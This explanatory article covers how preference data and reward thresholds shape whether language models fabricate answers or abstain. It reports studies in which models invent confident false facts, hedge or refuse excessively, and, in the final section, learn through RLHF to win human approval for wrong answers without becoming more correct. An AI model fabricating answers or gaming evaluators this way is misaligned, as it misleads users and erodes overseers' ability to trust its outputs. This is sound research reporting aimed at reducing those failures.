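# Ranking "I don't know" above fabricated answers in preference data

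## Why models fabricate and how preference data could teach them not to

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions by producing text that resembles the text they learned from. When a model lacks the fact it needs, it often produces a specific, plausible and false answer anyway. Researchers usually call this hallucination, though fabrication is a plainer word. The honest alternative is abstention, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know", because the model lacks the fact rather than because the request is harmful. Developers train models partly on comparisons between responses, and those comparisons can favour either fabrication or abstention. Developers can try to make them favour honesty by ranking "I don't know" above the fabricated answer.

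In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

When asked for a date, a model could give the true one, invent one such as 3 July, or say "I don't know". A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a record of which is better. Most people would rank the true date above the other two responses. But when the pair contains only "I don't know" and 3 July, the rater, who compares the responses, may reward the fabrication, because 3 July looks like a good answer to anyone who doesn't know it's wrong, and "I don't know" looks unhelpful.

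### From raw text to comparisons

A model is first pretrained to predict the next word across a huge body of text, which gives it most of its factual knowledge. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but bad at conversation. Yoav Goldberg points out in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) that it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since both occur in ordinary writing.

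Supervised fine-tuning then continues the same next-word training on a much smaller collection of questions and instructions, each with an answer a person wrote. The model learns to imitate those answers, so researchers also call this behaviour cloning.

Training on comparisons usually comes last. It exists because people find it hard to write down an exact formula for a good answer and much easier to say which of two answers they prefer. In the sequence that Nathan Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lays out, developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a numerical score. The usual basis is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

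$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the response the rater chose and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. The score of a response $y$ is $r(x,y)$, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, then pushes the language model towards responses with high scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

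Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. It trains the language model on the pairs themselves by minimising this loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D} \ln\sigma\big(g(x,y_w) - g(x,y_l)\big), \qquad g(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of preference pairs, and $|D|$ is the number of pairs in it. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under a frozen reference copy, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The positive constant $\beta$ controls how close the model stays to that copy. The loss has the same form as Bradley-Terry, with $g$, which is $\beta$ times the log-ratio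 of these two probabilities, in place of the reward $r$.

Suppose the chosen response is "I don't know" and the rejected one is "3 July". The loss falls as the model raises the probability of "I don't know" and lowers that of "3 July", relative to the frozen copy. If the labels were swapped, the same arithmetic would train the model to fabricate. Neither formula has a term for truth, so any preference for truthful answers has to come from the labels.

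### Fabrication from error-free data

False text on the internet causes some fabrication, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that base models would fabricate even if all their training text were true.

Their proof goes through a simpler task. Mix valid statements with random errors, half and half, and sort them. Any language model can do this sorting: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of plausible errors. Write $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ for the share of statements that end up on the wrong side ("iiv" is short for "is it valid"), and $\text{err}$ for the share of false statements among those that the model generates. Then

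$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements and $\delta$ is a measure of miscalibration. When the last two terms are small, a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its rate of sorting mistakes. Spelling follows patterns, so models sort it well and rarely misspell. Birthdays have no pattern. Nothing in a person's name gives away the date, and for every true birthday there are 364 false ones.

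For arbitrary facts of this kind the authors get a more concrete result. Count the questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, and divide by $N$, the number of training examples. This is the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$. With probability of at least 99% over the random facts and training examples,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |\mathcal{E}_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

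where $|\mathcal{E}_c|$ is the number of plausible wrong answers to question $c$. In the authors' example, 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, and the base model should then fabricate on at least 20% of birthday facts. That figure drops the correction terms, which are not always small. For a perfectly calibrated model and a million training examples, the full formula guarantees a fabrication rate of only about 8%. With a hundred million examples the floor rises to about 18%.

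Facts seen only once in training matter, even though a model could memorise them, because they help estimate how much the model never saw. The idea goes back to an estimator of Alan Turing's. If a fifth of the items in a sample appear only once, then roughly a fifth of further draws will be items that were not in the sample. A base model has no basis for answering questions about those unseen facts.

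A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text badly. Pretraining rewards calibration, which $\delta$ measures in a weak sense, as the gap between how often the model and the training text produce the responses that the model rates as fairly probable. Obituaries and biographies state dates of birth, so a calibrated imitation of them states dates about as often, whether or not it has the right one. Adding honest abstentions to the training text does not remove the problem, because the theorem already allows for them.

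The original bound, which Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), had no such allowance, since it did not include prompts or abstentions. *Innovation* (2026) restates their result in terms of the missing mass, the total probability of facts absent from the training data, and points out that one version of the bound becomes vacuous once the corpus is large enough.

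The singleton rate does not account for every fabrication. Country capitals appear often in training text, so the bound does not imply that models will get them wrong, and they rarely do. But books and articles also tend to appear often, in reference lists and on their authors' web pages, and invented references have been among the most notorious fabrications. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. More important for preference training, the theorem concerns calibrated models. Later training can break the calibration, and Kalai and colleagues say it should, because a model that does not fabricate will match the statistics of its training text poorly.

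### How true answers can teach guessing

Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to fabricate, even when the answers it imitates are good and include some honest abstentions. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained why in a 2023 lecture at the University of California, Berkeley. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he treated the pretrained network as containing a graph of facts and fine-tuning as learning a function that operates on the graph. If the fine-tuning data include a question about the genre of *Star Wars*, with the answer "Sci-Fi", the model learns to output what it knows, because that fact is already in the graph. But if they include a question about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the answer, "Solo", never occurred in pretraining, the model learns to answer without knowing the answer, even though the one in the data is correct.

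Goldberg restated the argument at greater length and described two possible outcomes. The model may memorise that single question and answer, which does no harm and little good. Or it may generalise, as its trainers want it to, and learn to make things up. The people who write the answers cannot prevent this, because they cannot see what the model knows. Copying a stronger model's answers has the same flaw, and it can also teach the weaker model to abstain on questions that it could have answered. In 2021, Leo Gao's *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* had already traced the problem to the fact that the human demonstrator may know more than the model does.

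Some of Goldberg's readers were unconvinced and asked why, if fine-tuning changes all of a network's weights, training on "Solo" would not simply add the fact. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to answer questions from memory and varied the share of examples that introduced new facts. The models learned those examples much more slowly than examples that fitted what they already knew. According to Kalai and colleagues' account of the results, fabrication fell at first and rose later in training. It rose because the models eventually learned the new facts, which made them less reliable on old ones.

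Schulman's argument was about guessing on questions that the model cannot answer, whereas Gekhman's team measured harm to answers that it already had, so their result is not quite what he predicted. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, attribute most of that harm to interference between similar facts. After a model learned that "Bergadena", an invented name that sounds like a city, is in Greece, it began making mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the researchers used the label "Loc_fcfb42" instead, the mistakes did not appear, even with many new facts. A general habit of guessing should have caused mistakes in both cases.

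Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) provide better support for Schulman. They found that when a model is asked unfamiliar questions, its fabricated answers tend to mirror the responses attached to the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. The model answers confidently if those responses are confident, but it can learn to abstain if they are "I don't know", provided that someone first works out which examples are unfamiliar to it. Learned guessing is therefore probably real, but it explains less of the damage from fine-tuning than it seemed to in 2023.

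### Schulman's proposal

Schulman wanted to use both imitation and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning examples would show the model how to express uncertainty, challenge a false premise or admit a mistake. He thought reinforcement learning could teach it when to do so, because it rewards or penalizes each of the model's own answers. Imitation cannot teach this because the right moment depends on what the model knows. He thought the approach was feasible because language models seem able to estimate whether they know the answer, at least on simple questions.

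Goldberg adds that some imitation has to come before the reward step, because a model that never produces "I don't know" can never be rewarded for it. He suggested a very high score for a correct answer, a medium-low score for abstaining and a strongly negative score for an error. He warned that the balance is hard to get right, since the model may learn to abstain too often.

According to The Decoder, Schulman complained that OpenAI's reward model at the time, which was trained on rankings, predicted which of two answers was better but gave no useful signal of how much better. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between two scores depends on how consistently raters choose one response over the other. If every rater puts "I don't know" above both a wrong birthday and a wrong drug dose, the two gaps can be the same, although the first error is trivial and the second could kill someone. A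 model needs information about the difference in severity to decide when a guess is worth the risk.

Schulman also worried that raters may lack the information to check a claim. The reward then tracks human approval, or in his words "what's convincing, what sounds right". Long answers make this worse because they usually mix true and false statements. In an extreme case, a hundred lines of code contain one mistake.

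An early result from OpenAI suggests that the worry was justified. A commenter on Goldberg's post pointed out that in the company's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, models trained only with supervised fine-tuning fabricated less than models also trained on human comparisons. Another commenter replied that this held only for the largest model. The result does not refute Schulman's argument, which concerns answers from memory, because the test used tasks in which the answer should come from a supplied text. But it is evidence against the idea that training on comparisons reduces fabrication regardless of what the raters reward.

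Preference data that teaches honest abstention therefore needs labels that reflect both the truth and what the particular model knows. "3 July" must rank below "I don't know" because it is false, however confident it sounds. But if a model gives the right birthday nine times out of ten, ranking "I don't know" above one of its occasional wrong answers trains it to withhold an answer it nearly always gets right. A birth certificate can establish the correct date, but finding out whether the model knows it requires testing the model.

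## Choosing how to rank correct answers, abstentions and errors

A developer who ranks a true birthday first, "I don't know" second and a false date last also has to specify, as a number, how much worse a false date is than no date. Without that number, the ranking doesn't determine whether a model should give a date that has a 60% chance of being right or say "I don't know".

### The threshold for answering

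Give a correct answer 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error $-L$, where the penalty $L$ is zero or more. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score, or average over many such answers, of

$$p - (1-p)L$$

Abstaining always scores 0. Answering therefore pays when this expression is positive, which means when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L} = t$$

With a penalty of 3, the correctness threshold $t$ is 75%. An answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.2 and is worth giving. At 70%, the expected score is −0.2, so the model does better to abstain.

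A developer can give credit for abstaining instead of penalizing errors. Adding $L$ to all three scores and dividing by $1+L$ makes them 1 for a correct answer, $t$ for an abstention and 0 for an error, without changing any decision. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version because the incentive is easier to see. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a guess is worth making only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

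| Penalty for an error, $L$ | Threshold, and equivalent credit for abstaining, $t$ | Expected score of an answer that is 60% likely to be right (abstaining scores 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

A penalty of 0 for wrong answers gives ordinary accuracy. Under this scoring, a random guess at a birthday scores higher on average than "I don't know", though it is right only about once in 365 tries. A penalty of 1 gives the "net score", right answers minus wrong ones, which Kalai and colleagues cite from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. They consider its 50% confidence threshold for answering arguably better than no threshold, but wrong for many uses.

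The rule is much older than language models. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues credit C. K. Chow with formalising the trade-off between errors and rejections (*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, 2026). Chow's 1970 paper dealt with pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. Under Chow's rule, the system rejects an input when the most probable class is not probable enough to justify the risk of a mistake.

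Terven and colleagues use a rescaled version in which a correct answer scores $1-t$ and an error scores $-t$. They point out that such a rule gives a model an incentive to abstain but does not ensure that it estimates its chance of being right accurately. If a model estimates that chance at 90% when it is really 60%, it will answer under a 75% threshold and lose points on average.

### From raters' preferences to a threshold

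A preference pair has no place for $L$, but raters' choices still imply a threshold once a reward model has learned from enough of them. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response that beats another a fraction $q$ of the time scores $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$ higher. Write $r_c$, $r_a$ and $r_w$ for the scores of a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer. Comparing expected scores as before gives

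$$t = \frac{r_a - r_w}{r_c - r_w}$$

The preference rates in this table are illustrations, not measurements.

| Correct answer beats abstention | Abstention beats fabrication | The two score gaps | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 2.94 and 0.41 | 12% |
| 95% | 95% | 2.94 and 2.94 | 50% |
| 60% | 95% | 0.41 and 2.94 | 88% |
| 95% | 40% | 2.94 and −0.41 | below zero |

When raters prefer correct answers to abstentions 95% of the time and abstentions to fabrications 60% of the time, most of them put the three responses in the right order, but the model still learns to answer whenever it has more than about a one in eight chance of being right. When fabrications win most comparisons with abstentions, as in the last row, the model learns to answer even when it has no chance of being right.

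The seemingly cautious 88% threshold comes from raters who barely prefer a correct answer to an abstention. High thresholds are hard to reach any other way because the gaps reflect how often raters agree, not how much is at stake. Suppose correct answers beat abstentions 95% of the time. A 75% threshold then requires the second gap to be three times the first, so raters would have to prefer abstention to fabrication 6,859 times out of 6,860. If they preferred it 99% of the time, the threshold would be only 61%. If raters are unanimous on both comparisons, the gaps have no finite value, so training keeps widening them and the threshold depends on when training stops.

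Perfectly accurate labels do not solve the problem either. Suppose a developer pairs each of the model's answers with "I don't know" and marks the answer as chosen if it is true and rejected if it is false. On questions that the model gets right with probability $p$, answering wins a share $p$ of the pairs. If the model cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, training pushes it towards answering whenever $p$ is above 50%. The developer has set $L$ to 1, perhaps without meaning to. Counting each pair that contains a fabrication $L$ times would fix this, because the weighted share of wins becomes

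$$\frac{p}{p + L(1-p)}$$

which is more than half exactly when $p > L/(1+L)$.

All this assumes that the model simply chooses whatever has the highest expected score. In practice, developers usually also penalise it for drifting away from the frozen reference copy. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. DPO includes the same penalty implicitly. The best policy under this combined objective is

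$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Take a model with one candidate answer, which is right with probability $p$, and let $O$ be its odds of answering rather than abstaining. If the model has no further way of telling whether the answer is right, then

$$\ln O = \ln O_{\text{ref}} + \frac{r_c - r_w}{\beta}\,(p - t)$$

KL-regularised training therefore makes the sharp cut-off gradual. The model answers more often than the frozen copy when $p$ is above the threshold $t$, less often when $p$ is below it, and exactly as often when $p$ equals $t$.

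How often the frozen copy abstains can matter a great deal. Suppose it answers 99% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.1. With preference rates of 95% and 60%, the trained model would still answer 63% of the time when it had no chance of being right. With both rates at 95%, the threshold is 50%, but the model would not become more likely to abstain than to answer until its chance of being right fell below 42%. If the frozen copy never abstains, neither will the trained model, which is the formal version of Goldberg's point that some imitation has to come first. The absolute size of the gaps also starts to matter, because halving both leaves $t$ unchanged but halves the push away from the frozen copy.

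### OpenAI's ranking

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer (OpenAI, 2025). A hedged answer expresses doubt, with a phrase such as "I think".

The ranking has no numbers, so it implies no threshold. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work or have worked at OpenAI, call the ranking in the December 2025 version "vague" and condense it to correct answer, then no answer, then wrong answer. In the text around the ranking, OpenAI gives some guidance by asking a model to express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does, and to take more care when a wrong answer could cause serious financial or physical harm.

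Its examples are more specific. One concerns MD5 hashes, strings of characters that a program computes from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears on many web pages, so the model should simply give it, and adding "If I remember correctly" is a minor fault. A model is unlikely to have memorised the hash of "gremlin", so it should say it isn't sure and recommend a tool. A wrong hash breaks the guidance even with a hedge, and is worse without one.

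Not all abstentions rank equally. OpenAI considers it only a minor fault when a model tries several approaches to a hard competition math problem and admits that it failed, but replying "This question is too hard for me" breaks OpenAI's guidance.

OpenAI has revised the document three times since then. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 version added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false premises. The current version, introduced on 29 October 2026 in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganised the guidance around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). The revision also dropped much of the detailed style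 guidance. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. Even so, it is safest to treat the five-step ranking as OpenAI's position in late 2025.

### Hedged and partly correct answers

An order that includes hedged answers leaves even more undecided about when a model should answer than an order with three outcomes. If the penalty for a confident error is 3, a hedged right answer scores 0.6 and a hedged wrong answer scores −1, the model should abstain when its probability of being right is below 62.5%, hedge between 62.5% and about 83%, and answer plainly above that. If a hedged wrong answer scores −2 instead, the five outcomes stay in OpenAI's order, but hedging is never the best choice, because either a plain answer or an abstention does better at every probability.

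In general, hedging is worthwhile only if it reduces the penalty for a wrong answer by a larger share than it reduces the reward for a right one. If it reduces the reward too little, the model will hedge almost everything. With scores of 0.95 for a hedged right answer and −0.5 for a hedged wrong one, the model would hedge whenever its chance of being right was between 34% and 98%. OpenAI also tries to prevent this. Under its guidance, a model asked why one company wants to buy another should give the reported and likely reasons and add that neither company has confirmed them, rather than reply that it's hard to say and all speculation.

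How much harm a hedge prevents depends on the reader. Kalai and colleagues note that some users disregard low-confidence warnings and may be better off if the model withholds an unreliable answer. For example, someone who skips over the words "I think" could still take the wrong dose of a drug.

Partly correct answers also need a place in the ranking. If a model can't give the date of Adam Kalai's birthday but can correctly answer that it is in autumn, that answer is less useful than the date but more useful than "I don't know", so it should rank between them. Similarly, OpenAI accepts "over 100" as the number of large animal species that went extinct in the last ice age, but not a falsely precise 127.

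Answers that mix true and false claims are harder to rank. If an answer contains ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. If a single mistake makes the whole answer count as an error and the threshold is 75%, the model should abstain, even though each claim is well above the threshold. Scoring each claim separately avoids this problem. It also suggests a useful kind of preference pair, in which both responses contain the same nine true claims, but the chosen one admits that the model does not know the tenth fact and the rejected one invents it.

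Some existing grading schemes can favor fabricated answers over abstentions. In WildBench, a benchmark that uses language models to grade responses to real users' requests, a "fair" response with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6 out of 10, while a response that does not meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4. Kalai and colleagues point out that "I don't know" may therefore score below a fabrication. If a developer turned such grades into preference pairs, the fabrication would be the chosen response.

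### Medicine and trivia

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, suggest a penalty of 100 for medical diagnosis and 1 for homework help, which means confidence thresholds of 99% and 50%. With a 50% threshold, a medical chatbot would give diagnoses barely more likely to be right than wrong, while a homework helper with a 99% threshold would withhold an answer that had a 98% chance of being right. They also want the penalty to reflect the work of checking an answer, which is tiny for trivia but may take hours for a formal proof.

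Errors on a single question can differ in severity, so sorting questions by subject is not enough. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a lift's capacity, where an overestimate could be dangerous but an underestimate is mostly an inconvenience. With a single $L$, both errors get the same score.

Abstaining has a cost too, and giving it 0 points hides this. If an abstention costs the user $A$ points, the threshold falls to

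$$\frac{L-A}{1+L}$$

With a 100-point penalty for errors, deducting 20 points for an abstention lowers the confidence threshold for answering from 99% to 79%. This deduction is plausible when someone needs medical information urgently and has nowhere else to look. A high penalty for medical errors is still reasonable, but it doesn't mean the model should abstain on every medical question it is slightly unsure about.

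Some abstentions can help the user more than others. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. Guessing ibuprofen and flatly replying "I can't answer that" both break the guidance. The model should say that it can't read the label and ask for the name of the drug. Preference data that treated all abstentions as equivalent would rank that reply no higher than the flat refusal.

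### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Developers could also state the penalty for errors in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues call a question with such an instruction an open rubric. The prompt might explain that errors lose 3 points, or that abstaining earns 75% credit. If errors carry no penalty, the instruction is to make a best guess. The same model can then guess in a quiz and abstain elsewhere, much as students guess more in exams than in everyday life. Because the prompt sets the penalty in advance, nobody has to decide afterwards how serious a mistake was.

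Open rubrics, which state the confidence threshold for answering in the prompt, were proposed for evaluations but could also help with preference data. Suppose a model gets a question right six times out of ten. A developer could mark answering as better than abstaining when the prompt states a 50% threshold, and abstaining as better when it states 75%. These labels would contradict each other if the prompts didn't state the thresholds, but with the thresholds included they teach the model how its behaviour should change with the stakes.

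Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold. For example, someone who asks about a drug dose does not add that a wrong answer loses 100 points. Tests with no stated rubric are closer to real use in this respect. If their scoring suited the context, these tests could also measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be, although Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that harms are difficult to assess.

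Models may ignore the penalty even when the prompt states it. Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 frontier models on school mathematics, medical questions and graduate-level science. They told the models that a wrong answer would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, allowed them to abstain and asked them to maximise their expected score. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, and more than 10% of their answers were wrong. At the higher penalties, they would have scored higher by never answering.

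The models in that test included Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner. When Kalai and colleagues tried open rubrics in February 2026 on newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, abstention rose with the stated threshold in all cases but one. The newer models may follow such instructions better, but the questions also differed. Kalai and colleagues asked for obscure facts, which a model either remembers or doesn't. The earlier test used school mathematics problems, where a model can work its way to a wrong answer that it assesses as correct. Mohamadi and colleagues concluded that prompts were not enough and put the penalty into the training reward.

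## What human raters can and cannot judge

Raters' preferences can set a sensible threshold only if raters can tell which answers are false. An invented birthday such as 3 July looks fine to anyone who doesn't know the real one.

### How many fabrications a rater has to catch

Suppose a rater compares a fabricated answer with "I don't know". With probability $d$ they spot the fabrication and choose the abstention. If they miss it, they choose the abstention with probability $q$. Abstention then wins a share

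$$d + (1-d)\,q$$

of the comparisons, which is more than half only if

$$d > \frac{0.5 - q}{1 - q}$$

Raters who believe an answer will rarely prefer "I don't know" to it, so $q$ is probably low. For abstention to win most comparisons, raters must spot about 47% of fabrications if $q$ is 5%, or 37.5% if $q$ is 20%.

Winning a bare majority of comparisons is not enough, because it implies a threshold near zero. Suppose $q$ is 5% and raters treat true answers just as they treat fabrications they have missed, so that a true answer beats abstention 95% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives these thresholds:

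| Fabrications that raters spot, $d$ | Abstention beats fabrication | Implied threshold for answering |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | below zero |
| 47% | 50% | about 0% |
| 60% | 62% | 14% |
| 80% | 81% | 33% |
| 95% | 95% | 50% |
| 99% | 99% | 61% |

Raters can also mistake true answers for fabrications. If they do this 20% of the time and spot 60% of real fabrications, the threshold rises from 14% to 30%. The model becomes more cautious, but only because raters penalise some true answers. The gap between the scores of true and false answers also shrinks from 3.4 points to 1.6, so training does less to favour true answers over false ones.

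### What OpenAI told its raters

Raters' instructions partly determine what they do when they are unsure. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected the ratings for InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. While they were producing training data for the reward model, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

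A rater who recognises a false birthday can reject it whether the instructions put helpfulness or truthfulness first, because a false date helps nobody. The order matters more when a rater only suspects an error, or when a long and useful answer contains one invented detail.

The instructions for the final evaluations told raters how to handle such trade-offs. They should usually prefer the more truthful and harmless response, but choose the more helpful one if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice. If two similarly helpful responses were false in different ways, raters should rank the one more likely to harm the user lower, or mark a tie if they couldn't tell. These rules roughly describe a penalty that grows with the stakes.

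OpenAI also encouraged raters to mark ties between responses of similar quality, but it dropped those ties when it trained the reward model. If a rater couldn't choose between a date and an abstention and marked a tie, the reward model wasn't trained on that comparison.

OpenAI also told the raters to reward "epistemic humility", and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. When they asked it what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately, although the pumpkin would very likely explode. When they asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there was no clear answer, but then made up what "some experts believe" about the benefits. Rewarding a humble tone evidently did not train the model to detect gaps in its knowledge.

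These instructions are old, and later ones are harder to find. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose values and collect training data, found no stated order of priority for GPT-4 or OpenAI's follow-up work.

### What raters reward

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked paid online crowdworkers to score 900 responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The responses, mostly from language models, answered requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A separate group of crowdworkers marked whether each response contained any of ten types of error. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each type lowered the overall score.

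Refusing a reasonable request lowered ratings the most, and factual errors lowered them much less. The refusal category covered replies such as "I'm sorry, I can't help you with that", so the study did not isolate honest admissions of ignorance. Still, people who mark down that reply are unlikely to rate a bare "I don't know" highly, which suggests that $q$ is low.

Factual errors may have had little weight in the ratings because raters didn't notice them, not because they didn't care about truth. A refusal is obvious at a glance, but raters have to check a fact to know it is wrong. When several workers marked the same responses, their agreement was 0.94 for refusals but only 0.64 for factual errors, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

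Inattention doesn't explain this well. Hosking and colleagues planted some responses written for a different request, and workers rated them below the alternative more than 97% of the time. But the workers also marked these responses as less factual, despite instructions to judge accuracy regardless of the request. The responses' irrelevance seems to have made them look less accurate. If good qualities have a similar effect, a fluent and well-organised fabrication will seem more accurate than it is.

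Raters also seem to dislike doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) counted expressions of doubt and certainty in four datasets of comparisons that developers had used to train a reward model. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, texts with such expressions won 9% less often than plain texts. Expressions of certainty gave no advantage, as they appeared in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of chosen ones. The raters were therefore not looking for bravado. (Reward models can pick up the dislike of doubt as well.)

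The differences are small, and raters may have been right to reject some of the texts. When Zhou and colleagues put multiple-choice questions to nine models, 32% of the answers that expressed doubt were right, compared with 53% of those that expressed certainty. If the hedged texts in the preference data were also less accurate, raters could have been reacting to errors rather than to the hedges. The counts don't show which they were reacting to.

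A fabrication can convince people without confident wording. In another of Zhou's experiments, 25 participants saw questions about obscure capital cities and the opening words of an AI system's answers, and decided whether to rely on each answer or look it up later. They relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that expressed certainty. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time. Hedges can therefore protect users who notice them, at least in a game where the wording is almost the only clue. This makes the raters' mild dislike of hedges more harmful.

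### Errors that sound right

Assertive wording makes errors harder to catch. In a second experiment, Hosking's team gave models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or authoritatively, and collected 1,500 responses. The researchers checked 300 examples for each error type themselves and compared their findings with the crowdworkers'. The workers reported too few factual errors overall. They undercounted errors most in assertive responses and did better on cautious ones.

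The workers wrongly reported more factual errors in the cautious responses than in ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims. Across the experiment, ratings of assertiveness correlated strongly with ratings of quality (0.68), but this doesn't show which caused the other, since better answers may also sound more assured.

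The researchers knew what they were testing when they did their own checking, and they concede that their annotations are not strictly unbiased. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, but they left refusals out of the main comparison, so the result is about hedged answers rather than abstentions.

Training can make the problem worse, because it pushes a model towards whatever raters approve of. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people caught a model's errors before and after this training. On QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each response and could see the passage. On APPS, a set of programming problems, ten students had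 ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

For QuALITY, the researchers trained one model on a reward learned from people's evaluations of similar arguments, and another on a reward learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they imitated a hurried human check by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests. In all three cases, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's output after training, but its correctness barely changed.

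The middle column of this table gives the share of wrong responses that people approved. The last column gives an estimate of how often abstention would have beaten the wrong response, calculated from those shares using the formula for $d$ and $q$, with $q$ at 5%.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong responses approved, before and after RLHF | Estimated share of wins for abstention, before and after |
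|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, evaluations of arguments | 41.0% and 65.1% | 61% and 38% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% and 70.2% | 56% and 33% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | 29.6% and 47.9% | 72% and 54% |

Wrong responses became about 60% more likely to win approval on both QuALITY and APPS. Wen and colleagues report the increases as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points.

By this estimate, the readers would have favoured abstention over wrong answers before training, but not afterwards, when they would have favoured the wrong answers. A developer who measured raters' accuracy at the start of training could therefore badly misjudge their accuracy at the end. The estimate is rough because nobody in the study compared an answer with "I don't know", and because the researchers counted people who were exactly 50% confident as having rejected the answer. Some of the errors counted as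 caught were therefore ones the reader was only unsure about.

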